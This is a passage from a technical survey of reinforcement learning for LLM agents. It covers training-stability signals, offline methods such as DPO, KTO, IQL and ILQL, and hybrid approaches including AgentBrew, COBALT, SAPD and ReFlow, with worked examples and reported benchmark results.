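If all 128 importance weights in a batch are 1, the effective sample size is 128. If one weight is 50 and the rest are 1, the effective sample size falls to about 12 because that one sample dominates the gradient. The average weight is 1.4, so a dashboard that plots only the average would make the problem look mild.

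A few dominant samples can also cause a jump in the gradient norm, which is the overall size of the gradient. In the tool-use experiment in *Stable Asynchrony*, a run with truncated trajectory-level ratios and a staleness of 2 had a brief spike in the gradient norm and then collapsed quickly. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) also track gradient norms alongside rewards in four failed GRPO runs with tools. Limiting the norm makes the step smaller, but the same few samples still determine its direction.

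Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In the FlashREINFORCE run that masked single tokens, entropy rose from 0.37 to 5.6 nats, which is equivalent to going from a choice among about 1.4 equally likely tokens to a choice among about 270. By then the policy's output was close to nonsense, and its training reward had fallen from 0.18 to 0.01.

A rising share of masked or clipped tokens means that the trainer is discarding more of its data, as in the GLM-5.2 run that lost 45%. But a low share doesn't guarantee stable training. Hou and colleagues trained a PPO-style baseline whose share of clipped tokens stayed near zero until the run collapsed at about step 90. PPO's clip doesn't apply to half of the extreme cases, so the share can stay low while the ratios spread.

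The reward itself can be a late sign of trouble. When FlashREINFORCE gave every token equal weight, the reward fell only from 0.43 to 0.40 while nearly half the responses ran into the length limit. Song and colleagues also tracked whether successive gradients pointed in the same direction. In stable runs this similarity settled near zero. In runs close to the stability boundary that later failed, it also stayed near zero for most of training and rose only around the time the reward dropped. That was too late to be of much use, so the surest test of a staleness setting is a run as long as the one planned.

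## Offline reinforcement learning from recorded trajectories

All the training runs described so far use generation servers and sandboxes while the model learns. Offline reinforcement learning uses neither during training, because it learns from recorded trajectories. The trainer computes the probability of every recorded token in parallel and updates the weights much as in supervised fine-tuning. It doesn't have to decode tokens, wait for slow rollouts or transfer weights to servers.

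Offline reinforcement learning still requires someone to collect the trajectories. For coding agents, according to *Kimi-Dev* (2025), building the environments and gathering reliable trajectories takes a lot of human labour and expensive calls to frontier models. Collection is easier to organise than online rollout because a slow attempt doesn't hold up training. Most methods also need a score for each attempt. A text-only dataset takes up little storage. At four bytes per token, 10,000 trajectories of 100,000 tokens take up 4 gigabytes.

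Evaluation also needs live environments, and it can take many attempts. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, tested models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with 16 attempts per task and ran the test three times, for a total of 24,000 attempts per model.

### Three recorded attempts at one task

Suppose a shop's support agent receives the request "Ana ordered the same lamp twice, please cancel the second order". The dataset contains three attempts:

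| Attempt | First action | Second action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Looks Ana up by email | Cancels the second order | 1 |
| B | Looks Ana up by email | Cancels the first order | 0 |
| C | Searches for Ana by name | Cancels the second order | 1 |

A and B begin identically and get the same reply, so they make their second choice in the same *state*, which here means the same history. B failed, but its first action was fine. The main families of offline methods differ in what they learn from B.

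### Imitation and preference losses

The simplest method drops B and imitates A and C:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{im}}=-\sum_{\tau\in D^+}\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid c_t)$$

Here $D^+$ is the set of successful trajectories, and $t$ runs over the tokens the model wrote. Golubev and colleagues used this kind of fine-tuning before their online stage. The training is stable and needs only a pass or fail label for each trajectory. But the model learns nothing from B, copies any detours in the successful trajectories, and has little data to train on when success is rare.

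Preference methods start from a compromise. The policy should earn a high reward but stay close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this stage of training:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\pi^*(\tau)=\frac1Z\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\beta$, which is unrelated to the label in $\pi_\beta$, controls how close the policy stays to the reference. With $\beta=0.5$, the probability of an attempt with reward 1, relative to one with reward 0, is $e^2\approx7.4$ times what it is under the reference.

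Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, turns this equation round. The reward equals $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term in $Z$, and that term is the same for two attempts at one task. Subtracting one reward from the other removes it, which leaves a loss that needs only a better attempt $\tau^+$ and a worse one $\tau^-$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^-)}\right)\right],\qquad\sigma(x)=\frac1{1+e^{-x}}$$

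In the pair of A and B, the shared email lookup appears in both terms and drops out, so the update affects only the choice of which order to cancel. In the pair of C and B, nothing drops out, and the update makes the email lookup less likely even though it was a good action. DPO can also work on single turns by comparing two actions that follow the same history. The update then penalizes only the worse action, but the dataset must contain such pairs and a judgment of each action.

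The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can decrease even when the better attempt becomes less likely, as long as the worse attempt's likelihood drops faster. A further problem for agents is that Yu and colleagues' derivation assumes the environment always gives the same reply to the same action. A sandboxed repository nearly meets this assumption, but on the live web the same action can get different replies, so one attempt may do better than another by luck.

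Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, or KTO, takes attempts one at a time, each with a label $a$ of +1 or −1:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb E\left[\lambda_a\left(1-\sigma\left(a\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}-z\right)\right)\right)\right]$$

Here $z$ is a baseline derived from the average divergence between the two policies, and $\lambda_a$ sets the relative weight of good and bad attempts. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that KTO can use unpaired successes and failures. KTO makes both of B's actions less likely, while A makes the same email lookup more likely again.

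Preference training can also leave the policy with too few ways of solving a task. The equation for $\pi^*$ multiplies the probabilities of two correct solutions by the same factor, so if one was 100 times as likely as the other, it stays 100 times as likely. Yu and colleagues add an entropy bonus, which in effect raises $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to a power below 1. With their exponent of 0.91, the ratio of 100 shrinks to about 66. The change matters most when the agent makes several attempts and a selector picks the best, because picking among near-identical attempts has little benefit.

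### Weighting actions by their advantage

Another route to $\pi^*$ is to imitate every recorded action, good or bad, with a weight that depends on its advantage:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}=-\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[e^{\hat A(s,a)/\beta}\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$$

In this formula, $s$ is the state and $a$ is the action. Suppose each action's advantage is its attempt's reward minus the mean reward of 2/3. Then actions in A and C have an advantage of +1/3, and those in B have −2/3. With $\beta=0.5$, their weights are 1.95 and 0.26, respectively. As $\beta$ increases, the weights move closer together and the method approaches plain imitation of the whole dataset. The data and weights are fixed, so the loss has no importance ratios or clipping, as noted in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), which uses the method to train a conversational model. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning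 for Conversation Optimization* (2025) uses a similar method that weights examples by reward.

All the weights are positive, so the policy still weakly imitates B's wrong cancellation. The exponential also lets a few examples dominate. With $\beta=0.5$, an action with an advantage of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with an advantage of 0.

### Estimating values from recorded actions only

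A value model can distinguish B's good first action from its bad second one, which a single reward for the whole attempt can't do. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $V(s)$ be the value of state $s$. Ordinary Q-learning trains $Q(s,a)$ towards the immediate reward plus the highest $Q$ available in the next state.

That maximum is unreliable offline because it includes actions nobody tried. Suppose ten untried actions each have a true value of 0.5, and the network's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the ten estimates averages 0.81. With 1,000 such actions it averages 1.15, more than the largest possible reward. An agent that writes text has far more than 1,000 possible actions. If it were training online, it would try the overrated action, get a low reward and correct the estimate. As *VLM Q-Learning*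 (2025) explains, offline training has no new experience to reveal the error, and each update passes it back to earlier states.

Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, avoids the problem by never asking about an unrecorded action. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train two functions in alternation:

$$\mathcal L_V=\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[w\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\right],\qquad w=\begin{cases}\kappa&\text{if }Q(s,a)>V(s)\\1-\kappa&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

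$$\mathcal L_Q=\mathbb E_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\left[\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\right]$$

With $\kappa=0.5$, $V$ is the average value of the recorded actions. As $\kappa$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best recorded action. The asymmetry applies only to the choice of action. The loss for $Q$ still averages over the environment's responses, so one lucky response doesn't make an action look good.

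After the email lookup, one recorded action led to a reward of 1 and the other to 0. With $\kappa=0.9$ and no discounting, $V$ settles where $0.9(1-V)=0.1V$, which gives $V=0.9$. The email lookup therefore has a value of 0.9, although only half of the attempts that began with it succeeded. The same calculation gives the starting state a value of about 0.98. Kostrikov and colleagues then extract the policy with the advantage-weighted loss. With $\beta=0.5$, B's lookup gets a weight of 0.85 and its wrong cancellation gets 0.17.

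| Method | Effect of B on the email lookup | Effect of B on the wrong cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of successes | None | None |
| DPO on whole attempts | None when paired with A; less likely when paired with C | Less likely |
| KTO | Less likely | Less likely |
| Advantage weights from whole attempts | Imitated with weight 0.26 | Imitated with weight 0.26 |
| IQL | Imitated with weight 0.85 | Imitated with weight 0.17 |

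The method can also combine the good opening of one failed attempt with the good ending of another. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes two approaches, one of which uses a simpler critic that predicts the average reward that followed each recorded action. This critic would give the email lookup a value of 0.5. Kostrikov and colleagues found that such one-step methods do very badly on tasks that require combining parts of several attempts.

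Joining attempts is harder for language agents than in the example, where A and B share a state because their histories match word for word. In a forty-turn coding attempt, exact matches are rare after the first few turns, so the value network has to recognise when two different histories amount to the same situation. The reward also arrives only at the end, thousands of tokens after many of the decisions that produced it. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) reports that the best $\kappa$ depends on the task and dataset and is therefore hard to choose without running the agent.

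The language-model form of the method, ILQL, dates from 2022. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, treated each token as an action and added outputs for $Q$ and $V$ to GPT-2 small. They found the advantage-weighted loss somewhat unstable on language models. So they left the imitation model $\pi_\beta$ as it was and adjusted its choices during generation:

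$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$$

Suppose the imitation model cancels the first order with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, and the advantages are −0.9 and +0.1. With $\eta=2$, the probability of correctly cancelling the second order rises from 40% to 83%. This method requires running a second network at every decoding step.

### Why the estimates should be pessimistic

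ILQL still needs a value for every token in the vocabulary when it generates text, including tokens that never followed the current history in the data. Snell and colleagues therefore add a term to the loss that raises the value of the recorded token relative to all the others:

$$-\alpha\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}}\right]$$

The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, which *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes as learning a lower bound on the true values.

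A short argument shows why a lower bound is safer than a best guess. Let $\hat Q$ be an estimate that is never above the true $Q$, and let the agent choose the action $\hat a$ with the highest estimate. Then $Q(s,\hat a)\ge\hat Q(s,\hat a)\ge\hat Q(s,a)$ for every other action $a$, and so

$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,\hat a)\ \le\ Q(s,a)-\hat Q(s,a)$$

If the agent picks the action with the highest lower bound on estimated value, its loss compared with any action $a$ is at most the error in the estimate for $a$. When the data contains many examples of a good action, this error is small and the agent does nearly as well as that action. Errors about the thousands of untried actions don't add to this loss, because a lower bound never overstates their value.

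For example, suppose one recorded action succeeded in 60 of 100 attempts and another in its only attempt. A naive agent picks the second because its average success rate is higher (100% versus 60%). The pessimistic agent picks the first because, at the usual 95% confidence level, its true success rate is at least about 51%, while the second's could be as low as 5%.

Pessimism also reduces the *coverage* a dataset needs. Classical error bounds, such as those that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions, require data on everything that any policy might do. With pessimism, good data on one good way of doing the task is enough. The agent then can't do much worse than that way, but it may miss a better one that nobody recorded.

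### How errors grow with the number of turns

Even a policy that only imitates the recordings can reach states they don't cover. A small mistake may lead it to such a state, where it is more likely to make another.

Suppose an expert's attempt lasts $H$ turns and each turn earns up to 1 point. The imitator errs with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per turn in the states the expert visits. In the worst case, the first mistake costs all the points from that turn on. Adding up the possible turns for the first mistake gives

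$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon\,(H-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}2\ \le\ \varepsilon H^2$$

where $\pi^*$ now stands for the expert and $\hat\pi$ for the imitator. An error rate of 1% can cost 8.2 of 40 points in forty turns, and 32.4 of 80 points in eighty. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth to the learner's inability to get back on track, and proves that no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case without further assumptions.

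Most agent tasks in this field give a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end, which lowers the bound. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) states the bound as $RH\varepsilon$, up to a constant, where $R$ is the largest possible total reward. With $R=1$, it grows linearly with $H$. If any mistake causes failure, an agent with a 1% error rate per turn fails a forty-turn attempt $1-0.99^{40}\approx33\%$ of the time.

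Foster and colleagues also show that $\varepsilon$ need not stay fixed as tasks get longer. For a deterministic expert and the logarithmic loss that language models use, their bound on the imitator's shortfall is proportional to $R\log|\Pi|/n$, where $n$ is the number of expert trajectories and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the model could represent. The number of turns doesn't appear in the bound because the same weights choose the action at every turn, and because minimizing the loss summed over the whole trajectory limits the chance of departing from the expert anywhere in it. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't increase the shortfall.

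The result assumes that the model can represent the expert's policy exactly, which may not hold when a small model imitates a much larger one. Sampled text is also not deterministic. Imitation can still work on long tasks, but they remain harder at a given error rate per turn. Recordings of mistakes followed by recoveries help because they show the policy what to do after an error. Importance ratios don't help here, because they can only reweight states that are already in the data.

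### AgentBrew: learning from an unfiltered batch

In *AgentBrew*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to operate GitHub, the note-taking application Notion and the database PostgreSQL. These applications come with no training tasks or tests of success, and repeated rollouts on live accounts would incur fees, hit rate limits and make irreversible changes. The model therefore explored each application once, proposed tasks and attempted them. The researchers discarded attempts that reached the turn limit and kept the rest, about 8,500 trajectories, without checking whether they had succeeded.

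Most of the attempts didn't complete their task, so a language model rewrites each instruction to match what the attempt achieved. Attempt B would get the instruction "cancel Ana's first order", which the agent did correctly. Hindsight experience replay, an older reinforcement learning method, did the same with goals in simulated environments (*Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, 2025).

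The next step gives each action a credit. If $\hat I$ is the new instruction and $h_t$ contains the tool calls and replies up to action $t$, the credit is

$$w_t=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(\hat I\mid h_t)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(\hat I\mid h_{t-1})$$

An action's credit measures how much easier the instruction becomes to guess once the model has seen the action and its result. Suppose the log-probability of B's new instruction is −60 at the start, −45 after the lookup, −10 after the cancellation, and −10 after an unnecessary listing of orders. The credits are 15, 35 and 0. AgentBrew sets negative credits to zero and scales the rest so that the largest is 2, giving weights of 0.86, 2 and 0. The model is then trained to imitate the recorded actions using these weights. Computing the credits for all the trajectories took about nine hours on four H100 GPUs.

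The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed, and an average score that includes partial credit:

| Training on the batch | GitHub | Notion | PostgreSQL | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 3.6 | 14.3 | 49.0 |
| Imitation of all attempts | 14.2 | 7.1 | 9.5 | 48.1 |
| Imitation of attempts approved by a language-model judge | 17.8 | 0 | 19.0 | 48.4 |
| AgentBrew | 21.4 | 14.2 | 23.8 | 58.5 |

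(The averages in the last column come from the three applications' scores. The paper gives 58.7 for AgentBrew.)

The completion rates are consistent with test sets of 28, 28 and 21 tasks. If those sizes are right, the original model completed 7 of 77 tasks, the filtered version 9 and AgentBrew 15, so the methods differ by at most eight tasks. The gain of almost ten points in partial credit is stronger evidence. Filtering failed on Notion because the judge rejected nearly every attempt, which left too little data to train on.

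Both steps helped on Notion. Training with the original instructions lowered the score from 70.1 to 65.6, and weighting all actions equally lowered it to 61.6. Lyu and colleagues also ranked the Notion trajectories by quality and trained on growing shares of them. The score rose from 61.7 with the best 15% to 70.1 with all of them. Larger shares also meant more training steps, so the test doesn't show that adding the lower-ranked trajectories helped as much as adding more good ones would have.

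Credit based on information can undervalue the action that accomplished the task. For example, if the cancellation tool replies only "OK" and the agent then opens the order to look at it, opening the order may get most of the credit. Because no weight is negative, AgentBrew learns to carry out tasks but gets no signal to avoid a particular mistake.

### Coding, web search and text games

Other recent experiments do train on attempts labelled good or bad. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned student models on successful trajectories from a stronger teacher, GLM-4.5, using 8,736 coding tasks. They then gathered attempts by both student and teacher on 4,578 other tasks, labelled them by running the tests, and trained on them with entropy-adjusted versions of DPO and KTO. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Bathys*, trained web search agents on a pool of earlier rollouts and trajectories from stronger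 models. Their undesirable examples include wrong and empty answers, timeouts, unsupported conclusions and needless searching after the evidence was complete. They tested the agents on 200 questions sampled from BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online.

| Test | Model | After imitation | After DPO | After KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 43.8% | 49.8% | 51.6% |
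| SWE-bench Verified, Yu and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | 51.5% | 52.5% | 53.5% |
| BrowseComp sample, Chen and colleagues | Bathys 9B | 53.5% | 49.5% | 57.0% |
| BrowseComp sample, Chen and colleagues | Bathys 27B | 65.0% | 63.5% | 66.5% |

Qwen3-Coder-30B gained 7.8 points, far more than the variation between runs. But the preference stage also added thousands of new tasks. Without a comparison model trained to imitate the successes on those tasks, it is unclear how much of the gain came from learning from failures. GLM-4.5-Air gained only 2 points, which Yu and colleagues attribute to a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning. It may also have had less to learn from a teacher in its own family.

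In Chen and colleagues' test, one standard error is about 3.5 points, so neither gain from KTO over imitation is conclusive. The 7.5-point gap between KTO and DPO at 9B is more suggestive, although KTO used the pool as single attempts and DPO used it as pairs. KTO also increased timeouts at 9B from 9.5% to 20% of attempts, even though the labels counted timeouts and excessive searching as undesirable.

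Value learning has worked on shorter tasks. Zhen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents*, trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on two text environments, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. Their agent sees its current subtask, a short summary of progress and the latest observation instead of the full history, which should make similar states easier to match. They trained the models to imitate expert demonstrations, used the resulting policy to collect more attempts, and then trained on both the demonstrations and the attempts with IQL and advantage weights. Mistral-7B trained this way scored 75.2 on unseen ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 65.1 for GLIDER, an earlier offline method that also uses subtasks. On unseen ALFWorld tasks, the scores were 97.0 and 74.8.

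The compact state probably accounts for most of the improvement, because imitation alone already beat the earlier methods. The offline stage improved performance further. A mix of expert demonstrations and the policy's own attempts worked better than either alone, as one would expect if the demonstrations show good actions and the attempts show what follows from bad ones. Adding more of the policy's own attempts stopped helping once the dataset was about twice the size of the expert data.

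### Judging a dataset

A dataset's success rate determines which methods can use it. If attempts succeed independently with probability $p$ and each task has $G$ of them, the share of tasks with at least one success and one failure is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

With four attempts per task, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is 87.5% at a success rate of 50% but only 18.5% at 5%. At the lower rate, DPO would have no pairs for about four fifths of the tasks, while KTO could still use the failures. It also helps to break down the success rate by number of turns. *SWE-Master* (2026) collected coding trajectories from two strong models and found that the success rate fell as attempts took more turns. Most of the solved attempts took 20 to 60 turns, so a dataset of successes alone has few examples of longer work. Before trusting any of these figures, one should check that sandbox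 faults haven't turned successes into failures.

A high success rate is of limited use if every attempt does the same thing. If all eight attempts at the date-parser task open with the same search, the data can't show whether another opening would work better. Researchers can check what a model could learn about a decision by grouping the attempts at each task by their shared history, then counting the different actions that follow and comparing their outcomes. Collecting attempts at several sampling temperatures, as in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, adds variety. For web agents, *Weasel* (2026) selects training data for importance and diversity.

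Computing importance ratios and the effective sample size requires recorded probabilities that reflect the sampling settings used during collection. Yu and colleagues, for instance, let the model choose only among its 20 most likely tokens, so every other token had a probability of zero, regardless of the raw model output. Logs of human work and of most closed models contain no probabilities, but imitation, DPO, KTO and advantage weighting can work without them.

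The last check is how far the data is from what the model being trained would generate. A simple measure is to compare the average log-probability this model assigns to the recorded tokens with the average assigned by the model that generated them. If the new model's average is 0.1 nats per token lower, a 4,000-token trajectory is $e^{400}$ times less likely under it, and no importance ratio can correct for that. *REGEN* (2026) describes reusing data from entirely different models as underexplored, especially for language models. Data from a related model may be close enough. When Lyu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 on the 32-billion model's trajectories, its average completion rate rose from 8.7% to 20.2%.

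If most recorded successes come from a strong model and most failures from a weak one, the policy can lower a preference loss simply by picking up the strong model's writing style. Comparing successes and failures from the same model guards against this. A round of imitation before the main stage can partly close the remaining gap between the policy and the recorded data, and Yu, Chen and Zhen and their respective colleagues all begin this way. *SAPD* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model write its own replies to the recorded histories.

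## When recorded trajectories can replace fresh ones

A fresh trajectory has two costs: the model has to generate its actions, and the environment has to run them. Several methods between online and offline training remove one of these costs or reduce both:

| Method | What the model still generates | What the environment still runs |
|---|---|---|
| Add one step to a recorded history and run it | One step | One step |
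| Add one step and let a teacher model score it | One step | Nothing |
| Replay a recorded opening, then continue online | The rest of the trajectory | The whole trajectory |
| Train on recent trajectories more than once | Fewer trajectories | Fewer trajectories |
| Refresh the dataset periodically | A new dataset at each refresh | A new dataset at each refresh |
| Train offline, then briefly online | Trajectories for the online phase | Trajectories for the online phase |
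| Use a simulator as the environment | Whole trajectories, plus the simulator's replies | Nothing, or occasional checks |

### One new step from a recorded history

*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), first published in February, trains models to solve programming problems over several turns. On each turn the model submits a program, and the environment replies with a test that the program fails. A reference model first makes 16 attempts at each problem, with up to three turns per attempt. The researchers keep attempts that contain at least one correct program, drop the easiest problems, and cut the remaining attempts into partial trajectories. Training then repeats a short loop:

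```
repeat:
    history  = sample(recorded_histories)
    programs = policy.generate(history, n=16)
    rewards  = share of hidden tests that each program passes
    update the policy with GRPO
```

The policy writes one program and stops, so no attempt has to wait for its own earlier turns. The tests still have to run. With $T$ turns per trajectory, the objective is

$$J_{\text{step}}(\pi)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{s_t\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\mathbb E_{a_t\sim\pi}\left[R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

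Here the histories $s_t$ come from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, whereas online training would take them from $\pi$ itself. Suppose the KL divergence between the two policies is at most $\eta$ after every history. Their probabilities for any set of next actions then differ by at most $\sqrt{\eta/2}$, and the differences between their histories add up turn by turn. Among policies within this limit, the one that is best on recorded histories therefore falls short of the true best by at most

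$$(T-1)\sqrt{\eta/2}$$

in average reward per turn. With $\eta=0.02$, the bound is 0.2 for three turns. For forty turns it is 3.9, which says nothing about a reward that can't exceed 1.

COBALT also ignores the effect of an action on later turns. This suits programming problems, because the model can replace a bad program with a good one on the next turn. It suits repository work less well, because searching for the date parser doesn't make any tests pass, so an objective based on immediate reward gives the search no credit.

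COBALT raised Qwen3-8B's score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming problems, from 32.3% to 38.5%, measured after eight turns, although no training history had more than three. COBALT's model scored 34.9% at an early turn, compared with 30.5% and 33.1% at the same turn for two published models that were trained from Qwen3-8B with online multi-turn reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a controlled comparison because the three models trained on different problems. They estimate that COBALT took 16.9 seconds per training example on 4 GPUs, while the better of the two online methods took 26.7 seconds on 8. COBALT therefore used about a third of the GPU time, not counting the collection of the recorded attempts.

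A related method, Prefix-GRPO, replays the opening of a teacher's trajectory in the live environment and lets the student continue from there (*From Trajectories to Prefixes* (2026)). The student doesn't have to generate the opening, but every attempt still needs a sandbox.

### A teacher in place of the environment

SAPD, the October 2026 method in which the model writes its own replies to recorded histories, also removes the environment. For each history the student writes eight replies, and a larger, fixed teacher model scores them without running any of them. The score of reply $i$ compares the two models' probabilities for its action tokens $A_i$:

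$$r_i=\sum_{k\in A_i}\left[\log\pi_T(y_{i,k}\mid c_{i,k})-\log\pi_\beta(y_{i,k}\mid c_{i,k})\right],\qquad \hat A_i=r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

$\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\beta$ is the version of the student that wrote the replies. In a group of four replies after a failed test in the date-parser task, one opens the parser and scores +2, one deletes the test and scores −6, and two rerun the test and score 0. The mean is −1, so the advantages are +3, −5, +1 and +1. A positive advantage means that the teacher favours the action more than it favours the student's other replies on average, whether or not the action would have worked.

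Subtracting the mean matters because a recorded history may be unfamiliar to the teacher, which can shift all the teacher's scores in the same direction. If the actions have equal lengths, a constant error per token cancels exactly. SAPD also scores individual tokens and penalises repeated or badly formatted actions, and neither step requires an environment.

Diao and colleagues compared SAPD with online distillation, in which the student works in the live environment while the teacher scores its tokens. SAPD's training steps were 4.7 times as fast on search questions with up to 4 turns, 10.9 times on WebShop with up to 15, and 12.4 times on ALFWorld with up to 50. Total training time fell by smaller factors of 2.3, 4.8 and 12.0, which implies that SAPD took about twice as many steps on the first two tasks. SAPD's final score was slightly lower on search and higher on the other two.

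The student's own histories are the most relevant, but the teacher may give poor advice after mistakes it would never make. The teacher's histories avoid that problem but may not resemble the situations the student gets into. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls this dilemma the prefix trap. Its method, ReOPD, replays the teacher's histories and samples early turns more often, because the two models have had less time to diverge by then. On mathematics with Python and on search tasks, ReOPD matched or outperformed online distillation without making any tool calls, and each rollout was at least four times as fast.

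A stronger teacher doesn't necessarily produce a stronger student. On WebShop, Diao and colleagues' student succeeded on 53.4% of tasks when its teacher had succeeded on 64.8%, and on 59.4% when its teacher had succeeded on 59.7%. The recorded histories came from imitation data, and the weaker teacher had also learned by imitation, so the histories were probably closer to its training data.

### Using a trajectory more than once

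Online training usually discards a trajectory after one use. *ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, October 2026) keeps recent trajectories and uses them to fill a batch when too few new ones are ready, which reduces generation and execution. The team first tried reusing a fixed share of the previous step's samples, but learning slowed and the final model was worse.

Their full method limits reuse in three ways. At most half of a batch can be old, each reused trajectory gets half the normal weight in the loss, and no trajectory can be more than one version behind. If $\lambda$ is the reused share of the batch and $\tau$ is the weight, the reused share of the gradient is

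$$\alpha=\frac{\tau\lambda}{1-\lambda+\tau\lambda}$$

With both at 0.5, old data makes up half the batch but only a third of the gradient. A small amount of old data can improve the gradient estimate, because averaging over more samples reduces noise. Old data also biases the estimate, but the bias adds to the mean squared error in proportion to $\alpha^2$, so the harm is minor when $\alpha$ is small and can outweigh the benefit as $\alpha$ grows.

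ReFlow's throughput was 1.07 to 1.92 times that of other systems on a multi-turn coding task, and up to 2.06 times on single-answer mathematics. But Tian and colleagues count every token the trainer processes, including reused ones. If half the tokens in a batch are reused, throughput can double without any increase in the supply of new tokens. Faster scheduling and moving GPUs between generation and training also contributed to the higher throughput. The reward curves, which are better evidence, show that a 4-billion-parameter coding agent reached rewards comparable to the baselines' in less time.

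Reuse has limits in fully offline training too. Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, trained code models on 8,321 recorded correct and incorrect solutions to programming problems. Ten passes over the data took between 35 minutes and 6.4 hours on one GPU. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters improved by 48% on a benchmark of simple Python problems. At its best learning rate, its score peaked after four passes and had fallen to zero by the seventh. The loss had no clip, so the model could always reduce it by making recorded wrong answers even less likely, which may have caused the collapse.

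### Refreshing the data or finishing online

A team can also train on a recorded set of trajectories for a while, collect a new set with the improved policy, and repeat. How much this saves depends on how often training reuses each set. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) updated the generation servers every 5, 10 or 100 training steps, but still generated new answers for every step. This schedule reduces waiting and weight transfers, but not the number of answers generated. To generate fewer answers, the trainer has to make several passes over each set.

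Another option is to train offline first and then run a short online phase. The offline training helps GRPO because fewer groups contain only failures. If it raises the success rate from 5% to 25%, each online step yields about 2.7 times as many groups of eight rollouts that contain both a success and a failure.

The gain from the online phase varies widely. Online training after an imitation stage raised the score of Golubev and colleagues' coding agent from 20% to 39%. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists results for two web research agents before and after online training. On BrowseComp-ZH, the Chinese version of BrowseComp, WebSailor-v2 rose from 28.3% to 44.1%, while DeepDive-9B fell from 15.7% to 15.1%.

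*Multi²* (2026) reports that an online phase helped a 3-billion-parameter agent more on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks than on tasks similar to its training data. On the similar tasks, the agent improved on the easy and medium ones and stayed about the same on the hard ones. The larger gain on unfamiliar tasks fits the theory, because those tasks lead to situations that the recordings don't cover.

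*Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) lists several methods from classical reinforcement learning for smoothing the switch from offline to online training, including keeping the offline data in the online training mix and calibrating the value estimates. Calibration matters after pessimistic training because the value model may rate every familiar action too low. A mediocre new action can then look like an improvement, and the policy may lose what it learned offline. Teams that switch to GRPO avoid this problem because GRPO has no value model.

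### A simulator in place of the environment

Recorded trajectories can also train a model of the environment, often called a world model, which predicts the environment's reply from the history and the agent's latest action. The agent can then practise in this simulator instead of in a real sandbox, browser or shop.

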